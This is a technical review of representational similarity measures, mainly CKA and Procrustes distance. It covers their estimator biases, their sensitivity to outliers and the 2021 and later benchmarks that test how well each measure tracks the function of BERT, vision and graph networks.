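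Some papers normalize the distance by the norm of only one representation. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) divides the distance by the norm of the second representation and subtracts the result from 1 to get a Procrustes score. With this formula, the score for B and the reference is 0.29 if the reference comes second and 0 if B does. Unlike Procrustes similarity, the score can also be negative.

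CKA also comes in several versions. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) distinguishes them by their kernel, their statistical estimator, and whether they report a cosine or an angle. Different combinations of these choices gave different outputs on the same ten pairs of synthetic datasets. Only the choice of kernel or estimator can change the order of individual pairs.

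The choice of inputs can matter as much as the choice of measure. Khaous and Wisniewski tested this with representational similarity analysis on repeatedly drawn subsets of the 28 English vowel categories. The rankings of the 16 trained and spectral representations had an average correlation of 0.838 between two draws of 14 vowels, but only 0.313 between two draws of five. For comparison, the CKA and Procrustes rankings on the English data had a correlation of 0.785. If two studies use different inputs as well as different measures, we can't attribute a disagreement between them to the measures alone.

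### Too few inputs

With few inputs and many neurons, both measures overestimate similarity. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) discusses the problem for CKA, which tends to 1 as the number of neurons per input grows, even for unrelated random matrices. In a high-dimensional space, the responses to different inputs are almost perpendicular by chance. Each kernel matrix is then close to a multiple of the identity matrix, apart from centering, so the two look alike.

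In *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023) analyze the same problem for Procrustes distance. The best rotation between two layers of N neurons has many free parameters, so it can fit chance correlations in a small sample. The error is largest when the true similarity is low.

When two layers of N neurons produce independent Gaussian noise, the true value of both measures is 0, so the expected estimate is entirely bias. For M inputs, the expected CKA is about N/(M + N). When M is much larger than N, Procrustes similarity is about 0.85·√(N/M). The table shows the results for 768 neurons.

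| Inputs | CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.071 | 0.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.008 | 0.07 |

The bias in CKA shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of inputs, but the bias in Procrustes similarity shrinks more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. Pospisil and colleagues prove that no faster rate is possible in the worst case, so halving the error can require four times as many inputs.

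The bias is smaller for layers with steep spectra. In the formula for CKA, the participation ratio of the layer's true covariance replaces N. An unrelated pair with a participation ratio of 10 has an expected CKA of 0.001 at 10,000 inputs. Pairs with different widths or spectra therefore have different amounts of bias, which affects comparisons between them.

A standard alternative estimator corrects the bias in CKA, but correcting only one of the two measures can make them rank pairs in opposite orders. Suppose one pair of layers has 50 neurons each and a true Procrustes similarity of 0.2, spread evenly over all directions, so its true CKA is 0.04. A second pair consists of unrelated layers with 768 neurons each. With 10,000 inputs, corrected CKA is about 0.04 for the first pair and 0 for the second, so it correctly ranks the first pair as more similar. Uncorrected Procrustes similarity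 is about 0.21 for the first pair and 0.23 for the second, which reverses the order.

Pospisil and colleagues provide a much less biased estimator of Procrustes similarity. It approximates the nuclear norm by combining unbiased estimates of powers of the cross-covariance's singular values. The user sets a limit on the remaining bias, and a stricter limit makes the estimates more variable.

Small samples are common in neuroscience. The frontal eye field data that Cloos and colleagues used had 278 components but only 462 rows, from 42 conditions at 11 time points. Neighboring time points are unlikely to be independent, so the effective number of inputs is probably even smaller.

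### Outlying inputs and neurons

A few unusual inputs can dominate either measure. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compare a representation X with a copy in which some of the inputs have moved. Let S be a group that contains a fraction ρ of the inputs, at most half. If all the other inputs move the same distance in the same direction, then CKA approaches

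(ρ / (1 − ρ)) · (‖mean of S‖² / mean of ‖x‖²) · √R(K_X)

as that distance grows. Here x stands for the response to a single input. Because of centering, moving S in the opposite direction has the same effect, so the formula also covers a single outlier. For one typical input out of 10,000 and a participation ratio of 10, the limit is 0.0003.

Procrustes similarity isn't immune to outliers. In the same case, it falls to 0.01. The measures differ mainly in how quickly they fall. Suppose the outlier moves in a direction that no other input uses, and let h be its squared displacement divided by the total squared size of X. With many inputs, the scores are approximately

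CKA ≈ 1/√(1 + R(K_X)·h²) and c ≈ 1/√(1 + h).

With a participation ratio of 10 and h = 0.5, CKA is 0.53 and Procrustes similarity is 0.82. With h = 0.05, CKA is 0.988 and Procrustes similarity is 0.976. An outlier lowers CKA more than Procrustes similarity when h is above 1/R(K_X), which is 0.1 here, and less when h is below it. In a large dataset, however, an outlier must move very far to change either measure much. Among 10,000 inputs, h = 0.5 means that the outlier has moved about 71 times the typical size of a response.

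Moving a whole group of inputs requires much less distance. Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two neighboring 1,000-dimensional cubes and moved one cube away from the other. Linear CKA between the original and shifted data soon fell below 0.2, although the points within each cube kept the same arrangement. Calculating both measures for this setup gives a CKA of about 0.22 and a Procrustes similarity of about 0.90 when the cube has moved 10 times its side length. At 50 times, Procrustes similarity falls to about 0.40.

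Davari and colleagues found the same effect in an image network trained on CIFAR-10. When they moved the responses to one class of images without crossing the boundaries between classes, CKA fell almost to zero, even though the same linear classifier still sorted more than 90% of the images correctly. They recommend using several measures together and suggest including Procrustes. Another option is a measure that uses only the order of the distances between inputs. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) gives bounds on how much outliers can change such measures, which depend on the proportion of outliers but not on how far they lie from the other points.

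Individual neurons can also have unusually large activations, especially in language models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with such large values in their middle layers, one or two principal components explain 50% to 90% of the variance there, while in models without them it takes hundreds.

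CKA between two such layers depends almost entirely on one or two directions. Procrustes similarity can also be high. If the layers share only one component, which holds 90% of the variance in each, their Procrustes similarity is 0.90, which gives little sign that they differ everywhere else.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

When the two measures rank the same pairs differently, a few checks can narrow down the cause.

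1. **Use the same data and normalization.** Compute both scores from the same centered matrices, and use normalized Procrustes similarity. Then compute the dimension factor φ and check that CKA · φ equals c². If it doesn't, the scores come from different data, different preprocessing or different estimators.

2. **Shuffle the inputs.** Put the rows of one matrix in random order and compute both scores again. Shuffling preserves both spectra but destroys the correspondence between inputs, so the new scores show how much similarity arises by chance. If they are close to the original scores, more inputs or corrected estimators are necessary.

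3. **Compare the spectra.** Calculate the share of variance in the largest few components of each representation. A component with a share far above 1/R(K_X) has a disproportionate effect on CKA. If one is present, look at which inputs and neurons contribute most to it, since it may come from a few outliers.

4. **Compare the three participation ratios.** For each pair, calculate R(K_X), R(K_Y) and R(XᵀY). A dimension factor well below 1 means that the representations overlap in fewer dimensions than they occupy, as for candidate B. A factor well above 1 means that the overlap is broad but at least one representation has a dominant component that the other lacks or has in a much weaker form.

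5. **Remove the top component and compute the scores again.** Take the largest component of the representation with the steepest spectrum. Its vector u has one entry per input, so we can remove it from every network by replacing each activation matrix X with X − uuᵀX.

The table shows the result of the last check for the two worked examples. This check removes the reference's first component in the first example and the spike in the second.

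| Candidate | CKA before | CKA after | c before | c after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, first component only | 0.954 | No variance left | 0.707 | No variance left |
| C, weakened first component | 0.575 | 1 | 0.887 | 1 |
| Spiked | 0.302 | 1 | 0.958 | 1 |
| Half-deleted | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 |

In both examples, the measures agree after a single component is removed, so that component caused the reversal. A network may still depend on it.

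A similar check is possible for individual neurons. *LastOPD* (2026), a paper on training one language model to imitate another's internal states, compares the layers of the two models by CKA, first with all neurons and then without the 1% with the largest average activations. In the five models it examines, the largest average is 32 to 83 times the median. Centering removes any constant part of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with a large average can still have a small variance. It is therefore better to choose the neurons to remove by their variance.

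If the reversal remains after removing the top component, you can repeat the procedure with the next few. A reversal that survives several removals probably comes from many smaller components.

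## The 2021 tests of sensitivity and specificity

The claim that Procrustes distance tracks functional differences better than CKA comes from a 2021 paper by Ding and colleagues. They proposed judging similarity measures the way statisticians judge tests, by sensitivity and specificity. A sensitive measure responds to changes that affect what a network can do, and a specific one doesn't respond to other changes. They found that Procrustes distance was the most consistent measure, but CKA was slightly ahead on some benchmarks, and every measure did poorly on the hardest one.

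Besides Procrustes and linear CKA, the 2021 tests included three measures based on CCA, of which projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) performed best. CCA finds pairs of directions, one in each network, along which the responses correlate as strongly as possible. PWCCA averages these correlations, giving more weight to directions that account for more of the first network's activity.

Their Procrustes distance is the normalized version, so differences in overall size can't explain any of their results.

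### Warm-up tests on BERT

Networks that differ only in their random seed make highly correlated predictions on familiar data. A measure with high specificity should therefore assign a small distance to corresponding layers of two such networks. To test this, Ding and colleagues took five pairs of BERT base models pretrained from different seeds. They computed the distance from every layer of one model to every layer of both models, then averaged over the pairs.

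If depth matters more than the random seed, layer 7 of the first model should be closer to layer 7 of the second model than to distant layers of its own model. Under PWCCA, it was closer to every other layer of its own model than to the second model's layer 7. CKA did best, placing the second model's layer 7 closer than layers 4 and 10 of the first model. Under Procrustes, this held only for layers that were four to five apart.

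The sensitivity test ranked the measures in the opposite order. Ding and colleagues deleted a layer's principal components one after another, starting with the smallest. To measure how much information this removed, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the layer's activations as input. The probe classified sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST-2) as positive or negative. They counted a deletion as detectable once the distance between the original and the truncated layer exceeded the average distance between models with different seeds.

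The table shows the results for BERT's last layer. The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Components left, out of 768 | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 23 | 63% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | About 115 | 70% |
| PWCCA | About 55% | About 346 | 75% |

By the time CKA detected the deletion, the probe had lost 17 of its 30 percentage points above chance. Procrustes did better, but it also missed a loss of 10 points. CKA's late detection fits the earlier result that it weights components by their squared variance. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) reports a similar threshold of 99% for CKA on an image network.

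CKA was the best measure at ignoring differences between random seeds and the worst at detecting deleted components. PWCCA was the reverse, and Procrustes was in the middle on both. We therefore can't tell from these warm-up tests which measure is best unless we know how much seed differences and deleted components affect a network's function. The tests are also based on the assumption that differences between seeds are unimportant, which later turned out to be only partly true.

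### The benchmark procedure

Ding and colleagues then replaced these intuitions with measured differences in function. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Collect a set of representations that differ in some respect, such as layer depth or random seed.
2. Choose a measure of function that assigns a number to each representation, such as probing accuracy. Take the representation with the highest accuracy as the reference.
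3. For every representation in the set, compute its difference in accuracy from the reference and its distance from the reference.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the accuracy differences and the distances.

Suppose the reference representation has 90% accuracy and three others have 85%, 80% and 70%, so the accuracy differences are 5, 10 and 20 points. If a measure gives distances of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.25 from the reference, it puts the last two in the wrong order.

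Ding and colleagues report two rank correlations. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, which is 2/3 − 1/3 ≈ 0.33 here. Spearman's ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks, which is 0.5 here. Spearman's ρ falls more the further a representation is from its correct rank, while Kendall's τ depends only on how many pairs are in the right or wrong order.

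Because the reference has the highest accuracy, ranking representations by their difference in accuracy from it is the same as ranking them from most to least accurate. The procedure therefore tests whether representations further from the best one also perform worse. Ding and colleagues chose the best representation as the reference because a large distance from a poor model would not imply a large difference in accuracy. A poor model may be far from good models but even further from other poor models that make different mistakes.

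They did not expect correlations close to 1, because a distance has to reflect every important difference between two representations, while each benchmark measures only one kind of function. By their standard, a good measure has high correlations across many kinds of function.

### Results on language models

The language benchmarks use three collections of BERT models. The first has ten BERT base models, each pretrained from a different seed and not trained further. The second has 100 BERT base models that other researchers fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, each with a different seed. Fine-tuning is further training on a particular task, in this case MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model judges whether the first sentence implies the second. The third has 100 smaller BERT medium models, which combine ten pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds.

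**Benchmark 1, layer depth.** The set contains all 12 layers of the ten pretrained models. The measure of function is probing accuracy on SST-2 or on QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question. Accuracy depends strongly on depth and only weakly on the seed, so this benchmark is a quantitative version of the first warm-up test.

**Benchmark 2** covers component deletion. For each of the ten pretrained models, the set contains 14 versions of one layer, with between 0 and 767 components deleted. Ding and colleagues repeated this for layers 8 to 12, because probes on earlier layers did little better than chance.

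The third benchmark uses the 100 BERT base models that were fine-tuned with different seeds. They perform about equally well on MNLI, but their accuracy on part of a dataset called HANS ranges from 0 to nearly 60%. HANS contains pairs such as "The judge saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the judge", which share all their words even though the first does not imply the second. A model that relies on overlapping words gets such pairs wrong.

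**Benchmark 4** uses 100 BERT medium models that differ in their pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. The measure of function is each model's accuracy on two stress tests, one with antonyms and one that requires numerical reasoning.

In benchmarks 3 and 4, accuracy is a property of the whole model, so Ding and colleagues compared the models one layer at a time and averaged the correlations over layers. The table gives Spearman correlations.

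| Benchmark | Measure of function | Representations | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Layer depth | QNLI probe | 120 | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| 1. Layer depth | SST-2 probe | 120 | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| 2. Component deletion | SST-2 probe | 140 × 5 layers | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| 3. Fine-tuning seed | HANS | 100 × 12 layers | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| 4. Both seeds | Antonymy | 100 × 8 layers | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
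| 4. Both seeds | Numerical | 100 × 8 layers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Average | | 3,740 in total | 0.580 | 0.557 | 0.544 |

Procrustes came second in five of the six rows and first in the other. It was more consistent in the sense that it was never more than 0.051 behind the leader, while CKA and PWCCA each fell more than 0.1 behind at least once.

Between the two measures, Procrustes did clearly better on component deletion and HANS. CKA was ahead by about 0.015 on both layer-depth tests. Its lead on the Numerical test was larger, but both measures' correlations there were close to zero.

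The difference between the averages is small. Without component deletion, Procrustes leads by 0.005 over the remaining five rows. The Kendall averages are 0.447 for Procrustes and 0.426 for CKA. Ignoring ties, Procrustes therefore put about 72.3% of pairs in the right order and CKA about 71.3%. The gap was larger on component deletion, at 84% against 78%.

#### Function on unfamiliar data

Ding and colleagues computed all the distances in benchmark 3 from ordinary MNLI sentences, not HANS sentences. The distances still contained some information about how the models would perform on HANS. Researchers might therefore be able to find signs that models will behave differently on unfamiliar data without having that data.

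All 100 models had the same architecture and started from the same pretrained weights, yet the differences between their fine-tuning runs affected function. A measure that ignored every difference between seeds would therefore fail this benchmark, even though it would do very well on the warm-up test on seeds.

Benchmark 4 was much harder. With 100 independent models, a correlation must be at least about 0.17 to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. On the Numerical test, Procrustes exceeded this in one of eight layers and CKA in two. Even these results are less certain than they look, because groups of ten models share a pretraining seed and so are not independent. On the Antonymy test, Procrustes did slightly better on average, but each measure was ahead in four of the eight layers.

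Ding and colleagues suggest two explanations for the low correlations. Accuracy varied less among these models than it did on HANS, and it may be harder to account for differences in pretraining and fine-tuning at the same time. They present the benchmark as a challenge for future measures.

### Results on image networks

The published version of the paper adds tests on ResNet-14, a small image network trained on CIFAR-10. For layer depth, Ding and colleagues used all 14 layers of five networks. They measured function by training probes on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). For the harder benchmark, they trained 100 networks from different seeds and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10C, a version of CIFAR-10 with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog.

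The main results table for these tests has an error in the CIFAR-10C row, where the Kendall correlation for Procrustes and the Spearman correlation for CKA are swapped. The appendix gives the correct values, which change the averages slightly.

| Benchmark | Procrustes, Spearman | CKA, Spearman | Procrustes, Kendall | CKA, Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer depth, CIFAR-100 probe | 0.485 | 0.507 | 0.376 | 0.359 |
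| Layer depth, SVHN probe | 0.363 | 0.372 | 0.272 | 0.255 |
| Training seed, CIFAR-10C | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.041 | 0.038 |
| Average, corrected | 0.303 | 0.312 | 0.230 | 0.217 |
| Average, as printed | 0.303 | 0.307 | 0.235 | 0.217 |

On average, CKA had the higher Spearman correlation and Procrustes had the higher Kendall correlation. The Kendall difference on each layer-depth test was 0.017, which means that CKA put only about 20 more of the roughly 2,400 pairs in the wrong order than Procrustes did. CKA's ranking errors on these tests tended to be smaller, however. These results give no good reason to prefer either measure for image networks.

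The correlations averaged for CIFAR-10C varied a lot between corruptions. For Procrustes, the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.171 for one type of noise to −0.225 for changes in contrast. A negative correlation means that networks further from the most accurate one tended to be closer to it in accuracy. CKA's correlation for contrast was also negative, at −0.145.

Ding and colleagues could not compute PWCCA for the image networks because there were fewer inputs than neurons. Procrustes and CKA can still be computed, but both overestimate similarity when inputs are scarce (see the previous section). Some of the low correlations might therefore be due to poor estimates of the distances.

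### How certain the differences are

For the HANS benchmark, Ding and colleagues used bootstrap resampling to check whether the differences between measures could be due to the choice of models. They drew 100 models at random with replacement from the original 100 and took the most accurate model in this sample as the reference. They then computed the rank correlation for each measure and recorded how these correlations differed between measures. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the middle 95% of the differences as a confidence interval.

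About 37% of such samples don't contain the most accurate model overall, so another model becomes the reference. The intervals therefore include some of the uncertainty from relying on a single reference.

The table shows Spearman correlations for five of the 12 layers. A positive difference favors Procrustes.

| Layer | Procrustes | CKA | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.361 | −0.01 to 0.19 |
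| 4 | 0.543 | 0.506 | −0.03 to 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.647 | 0.658 | −0.05 to 0.08 |
| 9 | 0.589 | 0.419 | 0.10 to 0.23 |
| 12 | 0.465 | 0.192 | 0.13 to 0.36 |

Procrustes had significantly higher correlations than CKA in layers 8 to 12. In layers 1 to 7, every interval for the difference included zero, and CKA had slightly higher correlations in layers 6 and 7. PWCCA had significantly higher correlations than Procrustes only in about the last four layers. The paper's main text calls the differences between all pairs of measures significant for most layers, a stronger claim than these intervals support.

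More than two-thirds of Procrustes's average lead over CKA on HANS comes from the last five layers. CKA does especially badly in layer 12. One possible reason, which the paper doesn't test, is that fine-tuning produces a few large components that separate the MNLI labels. If all 100 models share these components, they would look nearly identical under CKA, which would miss smaller differences that affect HANS performance.

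Ding and colleagues did not apply the bootstrap to the first two benchmarks because their representations are not independent. The 120 representations in the layer-depth benchmark come from only ten models, as do the 140 in each component-deletion set. Layers of one model share a seed, and so do truncated versions of one layer. Treating them as independent would make the intervals too narrow. Resampling whole models would avoid this problem, but ten models would give only a rough estimate.

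The lead on component deletion therefore has no confidence interval. It appears in all five layers, ranging from 0.055 in layer 10 to 0.166 in layer 12, but the layers come from the same ten models, so they are not independent confirmations.

### What the benchmarks reward

#### A single reference

Each set of 120 representations has 7,140 pairs, but the layer-depth benchmark uses only the 119 that include the reference. A measure could rank those pairs well and still misjudge the distances between other representations. In the HANS benchmark, all 12 layers have the same reference model, because accuracy on HANS is measured for the whole model. If this model is unusual, it affects the results for every layer.

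A researcher comparing representations may want to know which two of several networks are most alike, or how a layer changes during training. The benchmarks provide only indirect evidence about such comparisons, because they concern how far each representation is from the best one, which is not what researchers usually want to find out.

#### Accuracy as the measure of function

Two models can have the same accuracy and still behave differently. If each model answers half of the questions correctly, but one succeeds exactly where the other fails, the procedure records a functional difference of zero. A measure that places these models far apart would score worse for detecting a real difference.

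The same problem applies to probes. A probe for sentiment may perform equally well on two representations that contain very different information about grammar. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a few probes can't capture every difference, and give this as a reason not to define similarity directly by probing accuracy. They instead use several benchmarks and look for similarity measures that do consistently well. But the language benchmarks cover only five measures of function, and the similarity measures do well on just three.

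#### Deleting the smallest components first

The component deletion benchmark accounts for most of Procrustes's lead in the language average. According to the deletion formulas, both CKA and Procrustes similarity fall each time we delete a component from a copy of a layer. If the reference is the complete layer, both measures must therefore rank its 13 truncated versions in the same order.

The difference between the scores must come from the 126 representations of the other nine models, which differ from the reference in both seed and number of components deleted. To score well, a measure has to change more with the deletions than with the seeds. This is difficult for CKA because most of the deletions barely change it.

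The benchmark always removes the smallest components first, so it favors measures that give small components more weight. It includes no cases where a small component contains only noise, or where a large component is removed while the small ones remain. A score that counted the remaining components would probably do well, despite being useless for comparing complete layers.

The probe's falling accuracy in the warm-up test showed that the small components contained information about sentiment, so a measure that ignored them would miss the loss of that information. But the layer-depth benchmark gives some evidence against weighting small components heavily, since PWCCA does this and had the lowest correlations there. Ding and colleagues suggest that random seeds mainly affect unimportant components, which would explain why PWCCA exaggerates differences between seeds.

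Half of the 14 versions of each layer have 118 components or fewer, so the benchmark concentrates on severe deletions. A different choice of versions could change the size of Procrustes's lead.

#### The number of inputs

Chance similarity may also have influenced the BERT results. *GULP* (2022), which proposes another distance between representations, repeats three of the benchmarks. For the ten pretrained BERT models, it uses 3,857 MNLI sentences, or about five per neuron. With this many inputs, two unrelated layers with flat spectra would have an expected CKA of about 0.17 and a Procrustes similarity of roughly 0.38.

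The bias is smaller for steeper spectra, so deleting components also changes the bias. If the original tests used a similar number of sentences, some of the measured effect of deletion could come from this change. The 2021 tests did not correct either measure for this bias.

#### Small models and few differences between them

BERT base has 12 hidden layers of 768 neurons, BERT medium has eight layers of 512, and ResNet-14 is small even for an image network. Each benchmark compares models with the same architecture, so the results don't show how the measures would rank models with different architectures. The tests also don't include the large language models in which a few neurons have extreme activations.

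Ding and colleagues call the limited range of models and functions a weakness of their work. They propose adding different architectures and models trained on different amounts of data or on shuffled labels. Later researchers have applied the procedure to other networks, and *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) reports that the advantage of Procrustes was inconsistent.

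### Reproducing the tests

Anyone who implements Procrustes distance from the 2021 paper should correct its printed formula. The paper arranges activations with one row per neuron and one column per input, which is the transpose of the matrices used here. With this arrangement, the formula should be

d(A, B) = ‖A‖_F² + ‖B‖_F² − 2‖ABᵀ‖_*.

The printed version has ‖AᵀB‖_* instead of ‖ABᵀ‖_*. ABᵀ is the cross-covariance between neurons, while AᵀB has one row and one column per input. The nuclear norm of AᵀB can change when we rotate or reorder the neurons of only one network, so the result is no longer a Procrustes distance.

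If we compare the toy matrix X with a copy whose two neurons are swapped, the squared distance should be 0. The correct nuclear norm is 10, which gives 10 + 10 − 2·10 = 0. The printed formula uses a nuclear norm of 8, which gives 10 + 10 − 2·8 = 4.

The description of centering has a similar problem. It subtracts the mean of each column, but the columns in this arrangement are inputs, so centering each neuron requires subtracting the mean of each row. The paper defines the Procrustes minimization correctly, so these may be notation errors that did not affect the experiments.

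The code for the language benchmarks is public in a repository called *sim metric*, along with precomputed activations, distances and accuracy scores, so researchers can repeat the analysis without training any models. To test a new measure, they write a function that computes it and add its name to the list for each experiment.

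## What later tests found about tracking function

Later tests gave mixed support to the 2021 finding that Procrustes distance tracks function more consistently than CKA. Procrustes did slightly better in a study of vision models' behavior. CKA did better in most of the detailed results from ReSi, a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, and much better at matching layers between networks with different random seeds.

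*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, concludes that representational and functional measures need not correlate in general, which limits how well any representational measure can track function. If two networks behave very differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer explains the difference. But networks with different representations can still behave alike. Almudévar and Ortega found this asymmetry in experiments that counted two representations as functionally similar if their accuracy ratio was above 0.95. As representational similarity approached 1, so did the probability of functional similarity, whether they allowed only rotations between the representations, rotations with rescaling, or all affine maps. However, many pairs with low representational similarity were functionally similar too, so a low score is weak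 evidence of a functional difference.

### The ReSi benchmark

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested the 24 measures on 14 network architectures and seven datasets. The networks classify text, images or the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation network. The language models include SmolLM2, which at 1.7 billion parameters is much larger than the BERT models of 2021.

| Test | What a good measure should do |
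|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Place networks further apart when their accuracies differ more |
| Output difference | Place networks further apart when their individual predictions differ more |
| Label randomization | Separate networks by the share of random labels in their training data |
| Shortcut features | Separate networks by how reliably an artificial clue gave away the label in training |
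| Augmentation | Separate networks by how heavily their training data was altered |
| Layer order | Place layers of one network further apart when more layers lie between them |

Only the accuracy and output tests compare the measures directly with what networks do. Both use ten networks that differ only in their training seed. They score each measure by Spearman correlation over all 45 pairs of networks, so they don't rely on a single reference as the 2021 tests did.

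In the tests on labels, shortcuts and augmentation, each group contains five networks with the same kind of training. The tests score a measure by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if the measure ranks every pair within a group as more similar than every pair from different groups. A random ordering of the pairs would score about 0.44 with two groups and 0.17 with five.

The next table gives results for one network and dataset per domain: GraphSAGE on a graph of Flickr images, BERT on SST-2, and ResNet-18 on 100 classes of ImageNet. "Procrustes" here means the normalized distance.

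| Test | Graphs: Procrustes | Graphs: CKA | Language: Procrustes | Language: CKA | Vision: Procrustes | Vision: CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 0.28 | 0.27 | −0.14 | −0.06 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Output difference | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Label randomization | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Shortcut features | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
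| Augmentation | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Layer order | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.87 |

CKA scored higher in ten of the 18 comparisons and Procrustes in six, with two ties. CKA's largest leads were on label randomization and on the image network. One possible reason is that training on correct labels produces a few large components that separate the classes and dominate CKA.

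On the two tests of function, the measures' correlations never differed by more than 0.15. For differences in accuracy, only CKA's correlation on images was significant at the 5% level. For differences in output, every correlation was significant except the one for Procrustes on images. The 45 pairs are drawn from the same ten networks, so even the significant correlations are uncertain. On graphs and text, both measures tracked differences in individual predictions much better than differences in accuracy, which supports the earlier objection that accuracy is a crude measure of function.

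When Klabunde and colleagues ranked the measures over all tests, architectures and datasets, CKA came first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes was in the top half in every domain but first in none, which partly supports the consistency that Ding and colleagues had reported. For language models, Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or a related measure, distance correlation. For images, they recommend Jaccard similarity, which measures how much an input's nearest neighbors overlap between two representations.

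Normalization sometimes mattered more than the choice between CKA and Procrustes. Removing it raised the Procrustes score for label randomization in BERT from 0.49 to 0.86 and lowered the correlation with output differences on graphs from 0.63 to −0.18. The angular form of normalized Procrustes had the same scores as the distance in all 18 comparisons, as expected, because the two forms rank pairs identically.

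The benchmark compares only the last hidden layers of networks, except in its test of layer order, so its results on function may not hold for earlier layers.

### Matching layers and stitching networks

Stitching directly tests whether one network can use another's representation. A researcher joins the first part of one network to the last part of another with an affine map. If the combined network is about as accurate as the network that supplied the last part, the two joined layers count as functionally similar.

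Balogh and Jelasity compared this method with Procrustes, CKA and PWCCA on ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10. They fitted the affine map in two ways. Task loss matching trains the map so that the combined network classifies images correctly. Direct matching uses least squares to map one network's activations as closely as possible to the other's. The error of this fit can also serve as a distance between the layers.

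The table shows how often each method ranked the right layer as most similar in two sanity checks. In the first, every layer of a network should be most similar to itself. In the second, every layer should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in a network with a different seed.

| Method | Within ResNet-18 | Within transformer | Between ResNet-18s | Between transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
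| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Procrustes | 100% | 100% | 19.2% | 18.3% |
| PWCCA | 100% | 100% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Direct matching, by fit | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Task loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |

ResNet-18 has eight residual blocks and the transformer has 12 encoder blocks, so guessing would pick the right layer 12.5% of the time on ResNet-18 and 8.3% on the transformer. Procrustes was only slightly better than chance on ResNet-18, where CKA was almost perfect. CKA's advantage was much smaller on transformers, where it was still wrong about two-thirds of the time.

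The Procrustes result may be partly due to scale. Balogh and Jelasity's formula centers the activations but does not give them equal norms. If they applied it as written, a layer with small activations could look closer than the correct one. Scale does not affect CKA, and the affine map in direct matching can correct for it. In the 2021 tests, normalized Procrustes was almost as good as CKA at ranking BERT layers by depth, which also suggests that a gap of 77 percentage points overstates the difference between the two measures.

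Balogh and Jelasity argue that when the map between two networks is trained on task loss, it produces activations unlike any that the second network normally receives, yet the network still classifies them correctly. High accuracy after stitching therefore doesn't prove that two layers represent images in the same way, which makes it harder to test similarity measures against function.

### Ablation and behavior

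A linear probe measures what information a layer contains, but the network may not use all of it. In *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024) disabled groups of units and measured how each ablation changed both the network's performance and what a linear decoder could recover. All the similarity measures followed decodable information more closely than performance. Procrustes and CKA both did better on average than measures based on CCA, but their advantage was smaller for network performance. This weakens the 2021 evidence that relies on probes, but it gives no reason to prefer either Procrustes or CKA over the other.

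The best evidence for Procrustes comes from Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*. They compared 19 vision models on 17 sets of images, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with false colors. For each model, they trained a linear classifier on the activations and recorded its answers. They then measured how similarly each pair of models behaved, such as whether both failed on the same images or confused the same classes, and correlated these behavioral similarities with the scores from each representational measure.

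| Measure | Mean correlation with behavior |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.64 |
| Representational similarity analysis | 0.52 |
| Linear regression | 0.26 |
| CCA | 0.19 |

In a revised version of their paper, Bo and colleagues added datasets with new tasks, bringing the total to 20 datasets, and again found that Procrustes and CKA agreed most closely with behavior. Their design can detect differences that don't show up in accuracy.

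However, the correlations may depend heavily on untrained networks. The comparison included randomly initialized versions of four architectures. Bo and colleagues measured how well each method separated these from trained models using d′, the difference between average within-group and between-group similarity divided by the typical standard deviation. Procrustes had an average d′ of 3.70, and even the weakest behavioral measure reached 1.82. A measure that clearly separates trained from untrained networks can correlate well with behavior even if it ranks the trained models poorly.

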